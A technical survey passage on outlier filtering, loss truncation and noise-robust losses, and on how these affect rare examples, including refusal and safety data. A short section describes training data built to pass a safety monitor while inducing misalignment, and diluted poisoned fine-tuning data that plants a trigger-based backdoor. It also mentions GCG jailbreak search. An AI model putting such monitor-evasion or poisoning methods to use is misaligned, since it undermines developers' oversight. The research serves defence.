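In *CCI4.0*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese and English pretraining corpus of about 35 terabytes. They sorted its documents into 26 domains and computed a perplexity-based loss for each document. They removed documents with losses above the 99.5th percentile for their domain, using a separate cutoff for each domain because typical losses differed so much between them. Games had the highest losses, perhaps because writing about games uses specialised and unpredictable language. Law and government had some of the lowest, as did science and health, where terms and formats are more settled.

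A single cut-off would have removed documents mostly from the high-loss domains. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 50,000 about games, and the filter removes the 5,000 documents with the highest loss overall. If 8.1% of the games documents and 0.1% of the others are above the cut-off, the filter removes 4,050 games documents and 950 others. With a separate cut-off that removes 0.5% of each domain, it removes 250 games documents. Both methods remove 0.5% of the corpus, so the difference does not show up in the total.

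A separate cut-off protects only the group it is set for. If documents in some dialect make up 0.3% of the health domain and have the highest losses in it, a filter that removes the 0.5% of the domain with the highest losses deletes all of them. CCI4.0 also filtered its Chinese web text with some rules that were the same for all domains. One rule keeps only documents that average at least ten characters a line, which would exclude a classical poem with five or seven characters to a line.

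### The case for removal

Fine-tuning on a few unusual examples can make a model much less safe, even when none of the examples is harmful. Guan and colleagues used a length-corrected version of self-influence to pick 100 outliers each from Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They fine-tuned the chat model Llama 2 7B on each set of outliers separately, then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The average was 1.18 before fine-tuning. After training on 100 random examples it was 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly, but after training on the outliers it was 3.47 and 3.71. Training on openly harmful examples gave an average of 3.55. The same outliers also made six other models less safe, including the 70B version of Llama 2.

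Common toxicity screens mostly failed to flag these outliers, so a developer who checks only for harmful content would keep them. This is the strongest argument for scoring examples by their effect on the model.

The experiment trained models on outliers but did not test the effect of removing them. Fine-tuning on each full dataset, outliers included, raised harmfulness only to 1.38 for Alpaca and 1.61 for Dolly. By this measure, even a perfect filter could have improved the result by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Outliers mattered more in some mixtures. When they made up 1% of a set of about 2,000 Dolly examples, harmfulness was clearly higher than with random examples alone.

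Tests of actual filters show larger gains. *DataShield* compares several on 10,000 examples from each dataset. The table gives attack success rates on the DirectHarm4 benchmark, meaning the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Without LARF's top 20% | Without DataShield's top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15% | 14.25% |
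| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 50.25% | 47% |

Filtering prevented much of the damage in every row, but only in the first did the model end up nearly as safe as it began. (The table omits Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly because two rows of the published results for one model reappear, digit for digit, among those for the other. This looks like a copying error.)

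LARF helped less on specialised data, where fine-tuning had done less harm to begin with. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples and compared the result with random selection. On programming data, the attack success rate fell from 28% to 22% for Llama 3 and from 37.5% to 31.5% for Qwen2.5. On mathematics data, it fell by less than a percentage point for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and did not fall for Llama 3.1. Task performance hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

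*DataShield*, a different filter from Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), combines scores from three models so that the cleaned data can be used to train other models. They tested it on four models that were not used for scoring. The average attack success rate across those models, two datasets and two benchmarks was 48% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.1% after fine-tuning without the riskiest 20% of examples. Removing examples at random lowered it to 42.4%, so a small part of the improvement may come from training on less data.

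Reddy and colleagues tested their filter against GCG, an automated search for text that gets past a model's refusals. Removing the top 20% of Tulu 3 lowered GCG's success rate by up to 22% relative to training on the full set, across models from three families. The filter also worked better than asking a language model to judge which examples were unsafe. This result comes closer to testing rare-case behaviour than the others do, because GCG searches for each model's weak points instead of using a fixed list of requests.

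Almost all these figures are averages, so they don't show whether filtering helps with the rarest failures. DirectHarm4 is somewhat more informative than most benchmarks, since it covers four topics chosen because fine-tuned models often fail on them. But Li and colleagues break their results down by topic only for models trained on the 1,000 examples that LARF considers riskiest. Those models became much more willing to help with disinformation and phishing, for instance, but not noticeably more willing to help with physical harm. The first *DataShield* also reports results by topic only for models trained on its riskiest or safest examples. Neither paper reports results for the worst topic, or any percentile, for a model trained on filtered data. Wu and colleagues also report their main results as averages, and they leave multilingual data and fields such as law and medicine to future work.

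Li and colleagues also had the tested models always choose the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per request. This makes their results reproducible, but the test cannot detect a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand samples.

### What toxicity filters removed

Toxicity filters are the clearest example of cleaning that harms a minority. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make a language model less toxic, including further training on text that a classifier had rated non-toxic. The models then produced worse text when a prompt was in African-American English or mentioned a minority group.

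Xu and colleagues traced the problem to misleading correlations in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers. If the name of a minority group appears mainly in abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. A filter that uses the classifier then removes harmless text by and about that group, so the language model has less of it to learn from.

Later in 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also found that a classifier's bias carried over into the language model. The best models already had such low automatic toxicity scores that there was little room to show further progress, and the scores differed from what people perceived as toxic. This mismatch is a particular problem when the same kind of classifier both filters the training data and scores the resulting model. If the classifier wrongly labels a harmless sentence in dialect as toxic,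 it removes the sentence from the training data, and the model's score improves if the model stops writing such sentences.

Removing toxic text from the training data may also make a model worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removing the most toxic 9.2% of the Pile lowered the measures of toxic output by 18% on average, and the ability to identify toxic text by only 1%. The loss in identification was uneven. The filtered model lost 1.3 and 1.4 points on the two test sets where the unfiltered model had scored lowest (88.7 and 84.1), but lost nothing on one of the easier sets. The differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them, but they fit the pattern of an average hiding larger losses on harder cases.

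*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that toxic pretraining data can make a model easier to detoxify later. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but they were also better at classifying such text, and their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. This probably helps because suppressing toxicity can then disturb less of the model's other behaviour. After detoxification, models trained on toxic data could be less toxic than models trained without it, though too much toxic data seemed to make toxicity harder to control again. The study covers only toxicity, and its conclusion recommends testing whether other kinds of unwanted data have the same effect.

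Filtering out a kind of text does not always make a model worse at handling it later. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Models pretrained with the more precise version of the filter learned to refuse better than models pretrained on all the data. This may be because refusing a whole subject requires only recognising it, whereas telling abuse from an ordinary mention of a minority group requires examples of both. If so, filtering does the most harm where the line between acceptable and unacceptable depends on context.

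Rathi and Radford also show that filtering can cause less collateral damage when it removes smaller pieces of text. Unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents, so they compared deleting whole documents with excluding individual tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, excluding tokens did less harm to the neighbouring subject, biology. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the token-filtered model's performance on medicine, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. Wu and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning. When they kept the whole text but left the riskiest segments of answers out of the loss, the average attack success rate was 14.9%, about the same as when they deleted whole examples.

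### Data that passes the screen

Removing outliers also cannot be the only defence against someone who deliberately writes bad data, because they can make it look ordinary. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

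Even a sound score can fail if it is calculated for each example separately. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves could create a hidden backdoor when the training set also contained clean, contrasting examples. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same rate as without this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 16%, but only when a particular trigger was present. No fixed score for an example can capture this, because whether the example is harmful depends on the rest of the data.

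### When removal helps the tail and when it harms it

Removing outliers is most likely to help when the deleted examples cause failures and teach nothing the model needs for safety. Alpaca and Dolly fit this description fairly well. They are general instruction datasets, and researchers used them to fine-tune models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. A filter could therefore delete a fifth of the data without removing any of the examples that taught the models to refuse. The good results on these datasets do not show that the same filter would be safe to use on refusal training data.

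In refusal training, the choice of score affects which rare examples are removed. Scores such as LARF's rank an example as safer the more it resembles a refusal, so they would tend to keep even a refusal in a rare language, provided the model represents it like other refusals. Perplexity and self-influence may rank that refusal as an outlier because the language is rare. But with LARF's score, a long, careful answer to an alarming but legitimate question, such as how to respond to an overdose, may look more like compliance with a harmful request than like a refusal. Deleting such answers could make the model refuse people who need help. This is an inference from how the scores work, and the published tests do not cover it.

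Deleting by score is also riskier for small groups than deleting at random. Suppose a dataset contains ten examples of some rare kind. If a developer removes a random 20% of the data, the group loses two examples on average, and the chance that it loses all ten is about one in ten million. But a score tends to rank similar examples close together, so all ten could fall in the top 20% and be deleted. Reddy and colleagues' filter removes about 188,000 examples from Tulu 3, enough to include every example from many small groups.

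The number of errors in the data also matters, as it did in the image experiments. Bejan and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Paracrawl is noise, so a filter would have to be very poor to remove more good examples than bad. In Natural Questions, their question-answering dataset, about 16% of the annotations are wrong and another third are debatable, but many examples that look suspicious still contain useful information. They found that removing examples with high self-influence helped more when the test data differed from the training data, perhaps because a model that learns systematic errors scores better on a test that contains the same errors. But they also found that natural outliers could have high or low self-influence, so deleting a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked examples can miss many of them. As an alternative, they used an algorithm that adjusts how often the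 model sees examples from each part of the ranking during training.

Adding good examples can sometimes substitute for removing bad ones. Guan and colleagues found that mixing as few as five safety examples in with the 100 outliers made the resulting model less harmful. Adding more helped further when most of them were clear refusals, but not when many were neutral replies. Because so few examples can matter, a filter that mistakenly deletes five helpful ones may make a model noticeably less safe.

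## Dropping high-loss examples during training

Loss truncation skips whichever examples currently have the highest loss and repeats this choice throughout training, whereas a filter deletes examples once, before training starts. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, developed it for models that learn to write from flawed data, such as news headlines with facts that aren't in the article. It takes about as much compute as ordinary training, and people still use the idea. For example, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes filtering by loss when fine-tuning robots on human corrections.

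### Why one bad target matters so much

The loss on an example is infinite when the model gives the target zero probability. A model that predicts 999 targets perfectly but gives the thousandth zero probability therefore has a worse average loss than a model that gives every target only 1%. To keep the average down, the model has to give every target some probability, including the wrong ones.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to two clusters of points, a large valid one around zero and a small invalid one far to the right. The curve with the lowest log loss stretches across both and peaks at about 3, where there is almost no data.

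Kang and Hashimoto would rather minimise total variation distance, which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's answers from the reference answers. If the judge receives one answer, equally likely to come from either source, and guesses wrong with probability *e*, the distance is 1 − 2*e*. It is 0 when the judge can only guess and 1 when the judge is always right. A small share of bad data can change this distance only slightly. But the distance is hard to minimise directly, so they use log loss on part of the data as a substitute.

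Let *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the distribution of reference answers, *p*<sub>t</sub> what remains after dropping a share *c* of it, and p̂ the model. They prove that

$$\lvert \hat p - p_{\text{ref}} \rvert_{TV}^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log loss on the remaining data minus a term that does not depend on the model. The proof combines two facts. Dropping a share *c* of a distribution moves it by at most *c* in total variation, and by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the distance between the remaining data and the model is at most √(KL/2).

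Suppose a model matches 95% of the reference answers exactly and gives the other 5% zero probability. Its log loss on the full data is infinite, but dropping that 5% reduces the divergence to zero. With *c* at 5%, the bound on the distance is then √(0.1 + 0.0025), or 0.32, and the actual distance is only 0.05. A model can therefore score well even if it cannot produce 5% of the valid answers.

The bound holds whichever 5% is missing, and whether or not those answers were valid. The distance is also an average over prompts, so a model that answers 1% of prompts completely wrongly and the rest perfectly has a distance of 0.01, even if that 1% is every request of one kind. The theory therefore can't justify dropping the highest-loss examples in particular without evidence that those examples are usually wrong.

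### The procedure

Training begins with ordinary log loss on all the data, because nearly every loss is high at first and loss is a poor guide to an example's quality. This warm-up also lets the model learn from the good parts of flawed examples, such as their grammar. In the main experiment, the warm-up took 100,000 updates, half of the total.

The algorithm then records the losses of the last 10,000 examples and estimates their 1 − *c* quantile, *q*. If *c* is 5%, that is the 95th percentile. It updates the estimate every 10,000 examples. In each batch, it sets the loss of any example above *q* to zero:

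$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log \hat p(y \mid x) & \text{if } -\log \hat p(y \mid x) < q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A skipped example contributes no gradient in that step, but it stays in the dataset and is used again if its loss later falls below the cut-off. Because the cut-off is a quantile, the algorithm skips about a share *c* of the examples no matter how clean the data is.

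The loss of an answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens, so long answers tend to have higher losses. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total loss of 6.9, while an answer of a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total loss of 10.5. The algorithm would skip the second answer first, although the model predicts each of its tokens better. In safety data, this could lead the algorithm to skip long, careful answers, unless the developer divides each answer's loss by its length.

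### Evidence from headlines

Kang and Hashimoto manually checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large set of news articles, and found that 35% contained facts that a model could only have invented, such as the day of the week on which Microsoft released some software. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained such facts. High loss was a good sign of error in this dataset, but up to a fifth of the headlines above 40 were valid.

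Kang and Hashimoto judged the trained models with HUSE, a score that combines crowd workers' ratings with the models' own probabilities, and for which higher is better. Loss truncation raised HUSE from 0.55 to 0.58, with the quality part rising from 0.58 to 0.70 and the diversity part falling from 0.98 to 0.88. They consider the gain in quality worth the small loss of diversity, which is reasonable for headlines. But lower diversity means that the model covers less of the variation in human answers, which includes rare valid answers.

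Kang and Hashimoto also had crowd workers rate how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines, 3.51 for the best ordinary method and 2.96 for plain sampling from the ordinary model. The 3.79 score also depended on a second technique, in which the model writes many headlines and returns one of the 10% with the lowest loss. With that technique, the diversity score was only 0.12. They give no factuality rating for truncation alone.

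This experiment used *c* = 0.6. By the paper's definition, that means dropping 60% of the examples, but it may mean keeping 60%, since the best results in a later comparison came from values of 0.8 and 0.9. Either way, training skipped at least 40% of the headlines. Only about 35% were invalid, so even a perfect ranking would have dropped some valid ones.

### Where high loss is a poor sign of error

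In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the method on five datasets for summarising or simplifying text. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or similar item that was missing from the source. They also tried a version that ranks examples only by the loss on these kinds of items, because ordinary words make up most of an example's loss and can hide the difference between examples with hallucinations and those without.

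| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| MedEasi (medical text) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Loss truncation reduced hallucinations on every dataset, but more than 40% of outputs on three of them still contained hallucinations. After one pass through the data, the average loss on Cochrane was 0.65 for flawed examples and 0.44 for sound ones. On XSum, it was 0.049 for flawed examples and 0.043 for sound ones. The two groups overlapped so much that no single cut-off could separate them. The second version helped on two datasets and did worse than ordinary truncation on the other three. On XSum, unsupported names and numbers had lower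 losses than supported ones.

Some errors have low losses because they recur. Many Cochrane summaries include a sentence saying that the evidence is current to a date that the source text doesn't give. A model learns to predict that sentence and writes it with invented dates. In the sample outputs that Flores and Cohan print, the model trained with loss truncation avoided this mistake, so the method can prevent some recurring errors. But the more regular an error is, the less its loss will stand out. If an automatic judge consistently approved harmful answers to one type of request, a model trained on them would probably learn to predict those answers well. Loss truncation would then keep them and skip unusual correct refusals.

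*Don't Take It Literally* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested loss truncation on German–English translation data in which some English words had been shuffled, repeated or blanked out. Loss truncation sometimes did slightly better than ordinary training when the noise was light or moderate, but it did poorly when the noise was heavy. This may be because the noise was inside the sentences, so heavy noise left few clean examples to keep.

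High loss can also mean that a sentence has many good continuations. If the target is "house" and the model has divided its probability among "building", "hotel" and "mansion", the loss is high although nothing is wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, therefore look at the whole prediction for each token. Their error norm is the distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction of the target *y*:

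$$\text{error norm} = \sqrt{(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2}$$

where *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability of token *v*. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01, so that its loss is 4.6. If the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the error norm is 0.995. If it is all on one wrong token, the error norm is 1.40. The method skips only tokens with a high norm, where the model confidently expected something else.

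In one test, Li and colleagues took a million English–French sentence pairs and added pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source. The results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. Percentages are relative to the size of the clean data.

| Copied pairs added | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.5 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
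| Loss truncation | 36.5 | 33.2 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| Error norm truncation | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

Loss truncation did worse than ordinary training when 10% or 20% of the pairs were copied, and slightly better when more were. This is almost the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result, so the type of noise seems to matter as much as the amount. Error norm truncation did much better at high noise levels, but it also did worse than ordinary training at 10%.

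The error norm protects valid answers that the model is merely unsure about, but it gives less protection to exceptions. A model that has learned the "-ed" rule and confidently expects "goed" will have a high error norm on "went". In safety training, the equivalent would be a request that looks like thousands of harmless ones but needs a refusal. If the model confidently expects a helpful answer, the first tokens of the correct refusal will look like errors by both loss and error norm.

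### Retraining on the examples that fit best

A related method selects examples between rounds of training. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) train a model on all the data, keep the fixed share of examples that have the lowest losses, retrain on those, and repeat. Alternating between selection and training approximates finding the subset and model that together give the lowest total loss, which is usually too hard to compute.

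The method worked well against errors planted by the researchers. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, with all the mislabelled images in each class given the same wrong label, it raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Training on only the correct examples gave 90%. The method also removed backdoors. Shen and Sanghavi put watermarks on about 250 images from one class and labelled them as another, so that the model would misclassify any image with the watermark. After ordinary training, this attack worked on 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. After trimming, it worked on at most 1.3%, and accuracy on normal images stayed at about 90%.

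Dropping high-loss examples clearly improved behaviour on rare, adversarial inputs here, because some of the dropped examples had caused the weakness. The trimming removed 2% of the training set, about 1,000 images, at least 750 of which were harmless. Overall accuracy did not fall, but the test would not have revealed damage to a small group of images.

Accuracy also depends on the share of examples kept. Shen and Sanghavi knew how many examples were corrupted and usually kept 5 percentage points less than the clean share. On a small set of handwritten digits with 90% of labels correct, this gave 92.7% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for ordinary training. Keeping 10 points less than the clean share lowered accuracy to 91.1%, and keeping 15 points less lowered it to 90.6%.

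Another of Shen and Sanghavi's experiments shows how the method treats a valid minority. They trained an image generator on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing, with no labels, and kept the images with the lowest losses in each round. By the fifth round, every image kept was a digit. They wanted this result and called the clothing pictures "bad", but the only thing wrong with those pictures was that they were outnumbered. Shen and Sanghavi also prove a version of this for linear regression on a mixture of several patterns. If the procedure starts close enough to one pattern, and keeps a smaller share of the data than that pattern makes up, it converges on or very near that pattern, even if the other patterns are not errors.

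### A test in adversarial training

Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to try to make the model misclassify it, then trains the model to give the altered image its correct label. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the computation this takes by dropping part of the data once, early in training. They compared dropping random images, the images with the highest losses, those with the lowest, and a mixture of high- and low-loss images. They measured ordinary accuracy on unaltered test images and adversarial accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

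Training on all the CIFAR-10 data gave an ordinary accuracy of 79.7% and an adversarial accuracy of 44.6%. Dropping a random 20% of the images lowered these to 73.3% and 39.6%. Dropping high-loss images reduced ordinary accuracy but had only a marginal effect on adversarial accuracy. Dropping low-loss images greatly reduced both.

Kaufmann and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of two kinds of feature. Robust features stay reliable when an image is slightly altered, while fragile ones help to identify normal images but are easy for an attacker to change. An adversarially trained model relies mostly on robust features, so it tends to have high losses on images that only fragile features identify well. Dropping those images lowers ordinary accuracy but does little harm to accuracy under attack, where fragile features are unreliable.

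On MNIST, dropping 60% of the training images, half of them high-loss and half low-loss, left adversarial accuracy at 70.1%, almost the same as training on all the images. The paper reports this as an increase, but the difference was 0.06 points and results varied by more than 7 points between runs.

Ordinary and adversarial accuracy therefore need not rise and fall together, and developers have to measure both. The result is weaker evidence about rare cases. AutoAttack alters every test image, so adversarial accuracy is an average over mostly typical images. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the high-loss images as the tail of the data but do not report accuracy on rare kinds of image, where the lost ordinary accuracy might be concentrated.

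### What could happen to refusal data

No published study appears to have tested loss truncation on refusal data or other safety data. The nearest work, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), removes tokens that would weaken a model's safety before a customer fine-tunes it. When the data was very harmful, this protected models better than two methods that repair them after fine-tuning. But the method selects tokens for their effect on safety, so the results don't show what happens when developers skip correct refusals because of their high loss.

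In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 correct refusals, of which 1% concern one rare category of harm. After the warm-up, the rare examples have losses between 3 and 4, the highest in the dataset. The developer sets *c* to 5%, and the cut-off is a loss of 2.

The last 10,000 examples include about 100 rare ones. The algorithm skips the 500 examples with the highest losses, including all 100 rare ones, so the rare examples contribute nothing to the gradient. As the model keeps improving on the other 9,500, their losses fall and so does the cut-off, perhaps to 1.5. The rare examples' losses were at least 1 above the cut-off and are now at least 1.5 above it.

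The dropped examples can return only if training on other refusals lowers their losses faster than the cut-off falls. Otherwise, the algorithm skips them for the rest of training. The model may keep some of what it learned from them during the warm-up, since Maini and colleagues found that image classifiers forget rare examples slowly, but it learns nothing more from them. Because the category is so small, the average refusal rate can still rise if the model improves a little on everything else.

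A separate quantile for each category, like the cut-offs for each domain in CCI4.0, would prevent this. The algorithm would compare rare examples only with one another and skip the worst 5% of each category:

| Last 10,000 examples | Skipped with one cut-off | Skipped with a cut-off for each category |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 common examples | 400 | 495 |
| 100 rare examples | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

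The second version still trains on 95% of the rare category but, like the CCI4.0 cut-offs, it protects only the groups it is set for. It also needs a longer record of losses for rare categories, because five examples out of 100 are too few to estimate a quantile reliably. If 20 of the 100 rare examples were wrong, at least 15 of the errors would remain. The developer could instead have a person read the highest-loss 5% of the rare category (50 examples in this dataset) before training continues.

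## Loss functions that limit the influence of single examples

A developer can keep suspicious examples in the training data and change the loss to limit how much any single example affects the model. Researchers call such losses noise-robust because they limit the influence of wrong labels. Some reduce the influence of badly fitting examples almost to zero, so the model may learn little from rare valid examples. Others leave badly fitting examples with nearly all their influence or even increase it, so the word "robust" in a method's name does not indicate how the method treats rare valid examples.

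### Between cross-entropy and absolute error

Let *f* be the probability that a classifier gives to the label in the data. The usual loss, −log *f*, is called cross-entropy and has no upper limit. Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, which comes to 2 − 2*f*, so it never exceeds 2. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that connects the two:

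$$L_q = \frac{1-f^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At *q* = 1 this is 1 − *f*, half the mean absolute error, and as *q* approaches zero it turns into cross-entropy. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_q = -f^{\,q-1}\,\nabla f = f^{\,q}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{f}\nabla f\Big)$$

and the part in brackets is the gradient of cross-entropy. Generalized cross-entropy therefore multiplies each example's usual pull by *f<sup>q</sup>*. With *q* = 0.7, the value in Zhang and Sabuncu's main experiments, an example at *f* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its pull and one at *f* = 0.01 keeps 4%. It would take 25 examples of the second kind to pull as hard as one of them did before.

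The table shows the pull on the model's raw score for the label, which is 1 − *f* for cross-entropy.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, *q* = 0.7 | Absolute error (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The worst-fitting example in the table has ten times as much influence as the best-fitting one under cross-entropy, but less than half as much under generalized cross-entropy. If a developer used generalized cross-entropy to train a language model on refusals, a refusal whose opening word the model gave a very low probability would do little to raise that probability.

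The appeal of absolute error comes from an earlier proof by Ghosh and colleagues. Suppose a dataset has *c* classes and a share η of its labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. Whatever the model predicts, the values of 1 − *f* for all *c* possible labels add up to *c* − 1. If *L* is the loss on the true label, the expected loss on the label in the data is then

$$(1-\eta)L + \frac{\eta}{c-1}\,(c-1-L) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta c}{c-1}\Big)L + \eta$$

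With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, the expected loss is 0.56*L* + 0.4, where *L* is the expected loss with correct labels. The same model minimises both losses as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

The proof locates the minimum but does not show that training will reach it. On CIFAR-100 with no added label errors, Zhang and Sabuncu's network got at most 38.3% of test images right in 2,000 passes through the data with absolute error, but reached 39.9% after seven passes with cross-entropy. The table suggests that training with absolute error is slow because every example has little pull at first. An untrained model with a hundred classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so each example starts with about 1% of the pull it would have with cross-entropy, whether its label is right or wrong.

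### Gains in accuracy and their cost

Generalized cross-entropy avoids most of this problem. These are Zhang and Sabuncu's test accuracies after they replaced a share of the training labels at random:

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalized | Truncated generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 87.0% | 83.7% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
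| CIFAR-100, 20% | 58.7% | 15.8% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |

Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated version gives the same constant loss to every example with *f* below a threshold, which they set at 0.5. A constant loss has zero gradient, so the model learns nothing from those examples. This resembles Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation, but their quantile cutoff always discards a set share of examples, while a fixed threshold discards none once the model fits all the data. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on everything for the first 40 or 80 passes and then rechecked the whole dataset every ten passes, so a discarded example could return.

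Both versions rely on wrong labels getting low probabilities. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested noise that instead swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. At 40% noise, generalized cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below cross-entropy's 80.1%. They suggest that the network had become confident in the wrong labels. The invented dates in medical summaries were errors of the same kind.

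On clean data, raising *q* slowed training and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023) attribute this kind of problem to using one setting for all examples, which reduces the influence of correct examples along with wrong ones. They train a small network to choose a setting for each example, which could protect rare valid examples if the network can tell them from errors.

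### Hard classes and symmetric cross-entropy

Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy also learn some examples poorly when labels are noisy. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and examined each class separately. At the end of training, accuracy was above 90% on an easy class but only about 60% on the hardest. Even on correctly labelled training images from the hardest class, the network's average confidence was only about 0.5. A network trained on clean labels eventually learned all ten classes about equally well.

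Their remedy adds a second term, reverse cross-entropy, in which the label and the prediction trade places. The formula then contains the logarithm of zero, which they replace with a negative constant *A*. The term simplifies to −*A*(1 − *f*), so it is absolute error again, multiplied by a constant. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = a\,(-\log f) + b\,(-A)(1-f)$$

With their settings of *a* = 0.1, *b* = 1 and *A* = −6, an example's pull is its cross-entropy pull multiplied by 0.1 + 6*f*. This factor is 3.1 at *f* = 0.5 and 0.16 at *f* = 0.01. The loss therefore mainly helps examples that the model has half learned, such as those in the hardest class. Examples that the model gets badly wrong gain much less. They still keep at least a tenth of their cross-entropy pull, whereas under generalized cross-entropy their pull can fall to zero.

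In the experiment with 40% wrong labels, symmetric cross-entropy raised accuracy on the worst class to about 75%, while the best class reached 95%. This noise-robust loss improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class. But every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images, so the hard classes are easily confused rather than rare.

Wang and colleagues also compared average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the three losses:

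| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| 40% | 78.7% | 82.4% | 85.3% |

They suspect that the other methods, including generalized cross-entropy, also under-learn hard classes late in training, but they show no results by class for that loss. The gains were smaller on real labelling errors. On a million clothing photos from online shops, about 38% of them mislabelled, accuracy was 68.8% with cross-entropy, 69.8% with generalized cross-entropy and 71.0% with symmetric cross-entropy.

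### Preference pairs that someone may have swapped

The usual error in preference training is a swapped pair, in which the data marks the worse answer as preferred. Swaps bias plain DPO, as Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, and a tenth of the labels are swapped at random. Only 82% of the labels then favour that answer, and DPO learns a margin of 1.5 instead of 2.2.

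Plain DPO gives a pair with margin *m* the loss ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*) and the weight σ(−*m*). Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and averages the losses for the two possible orders:

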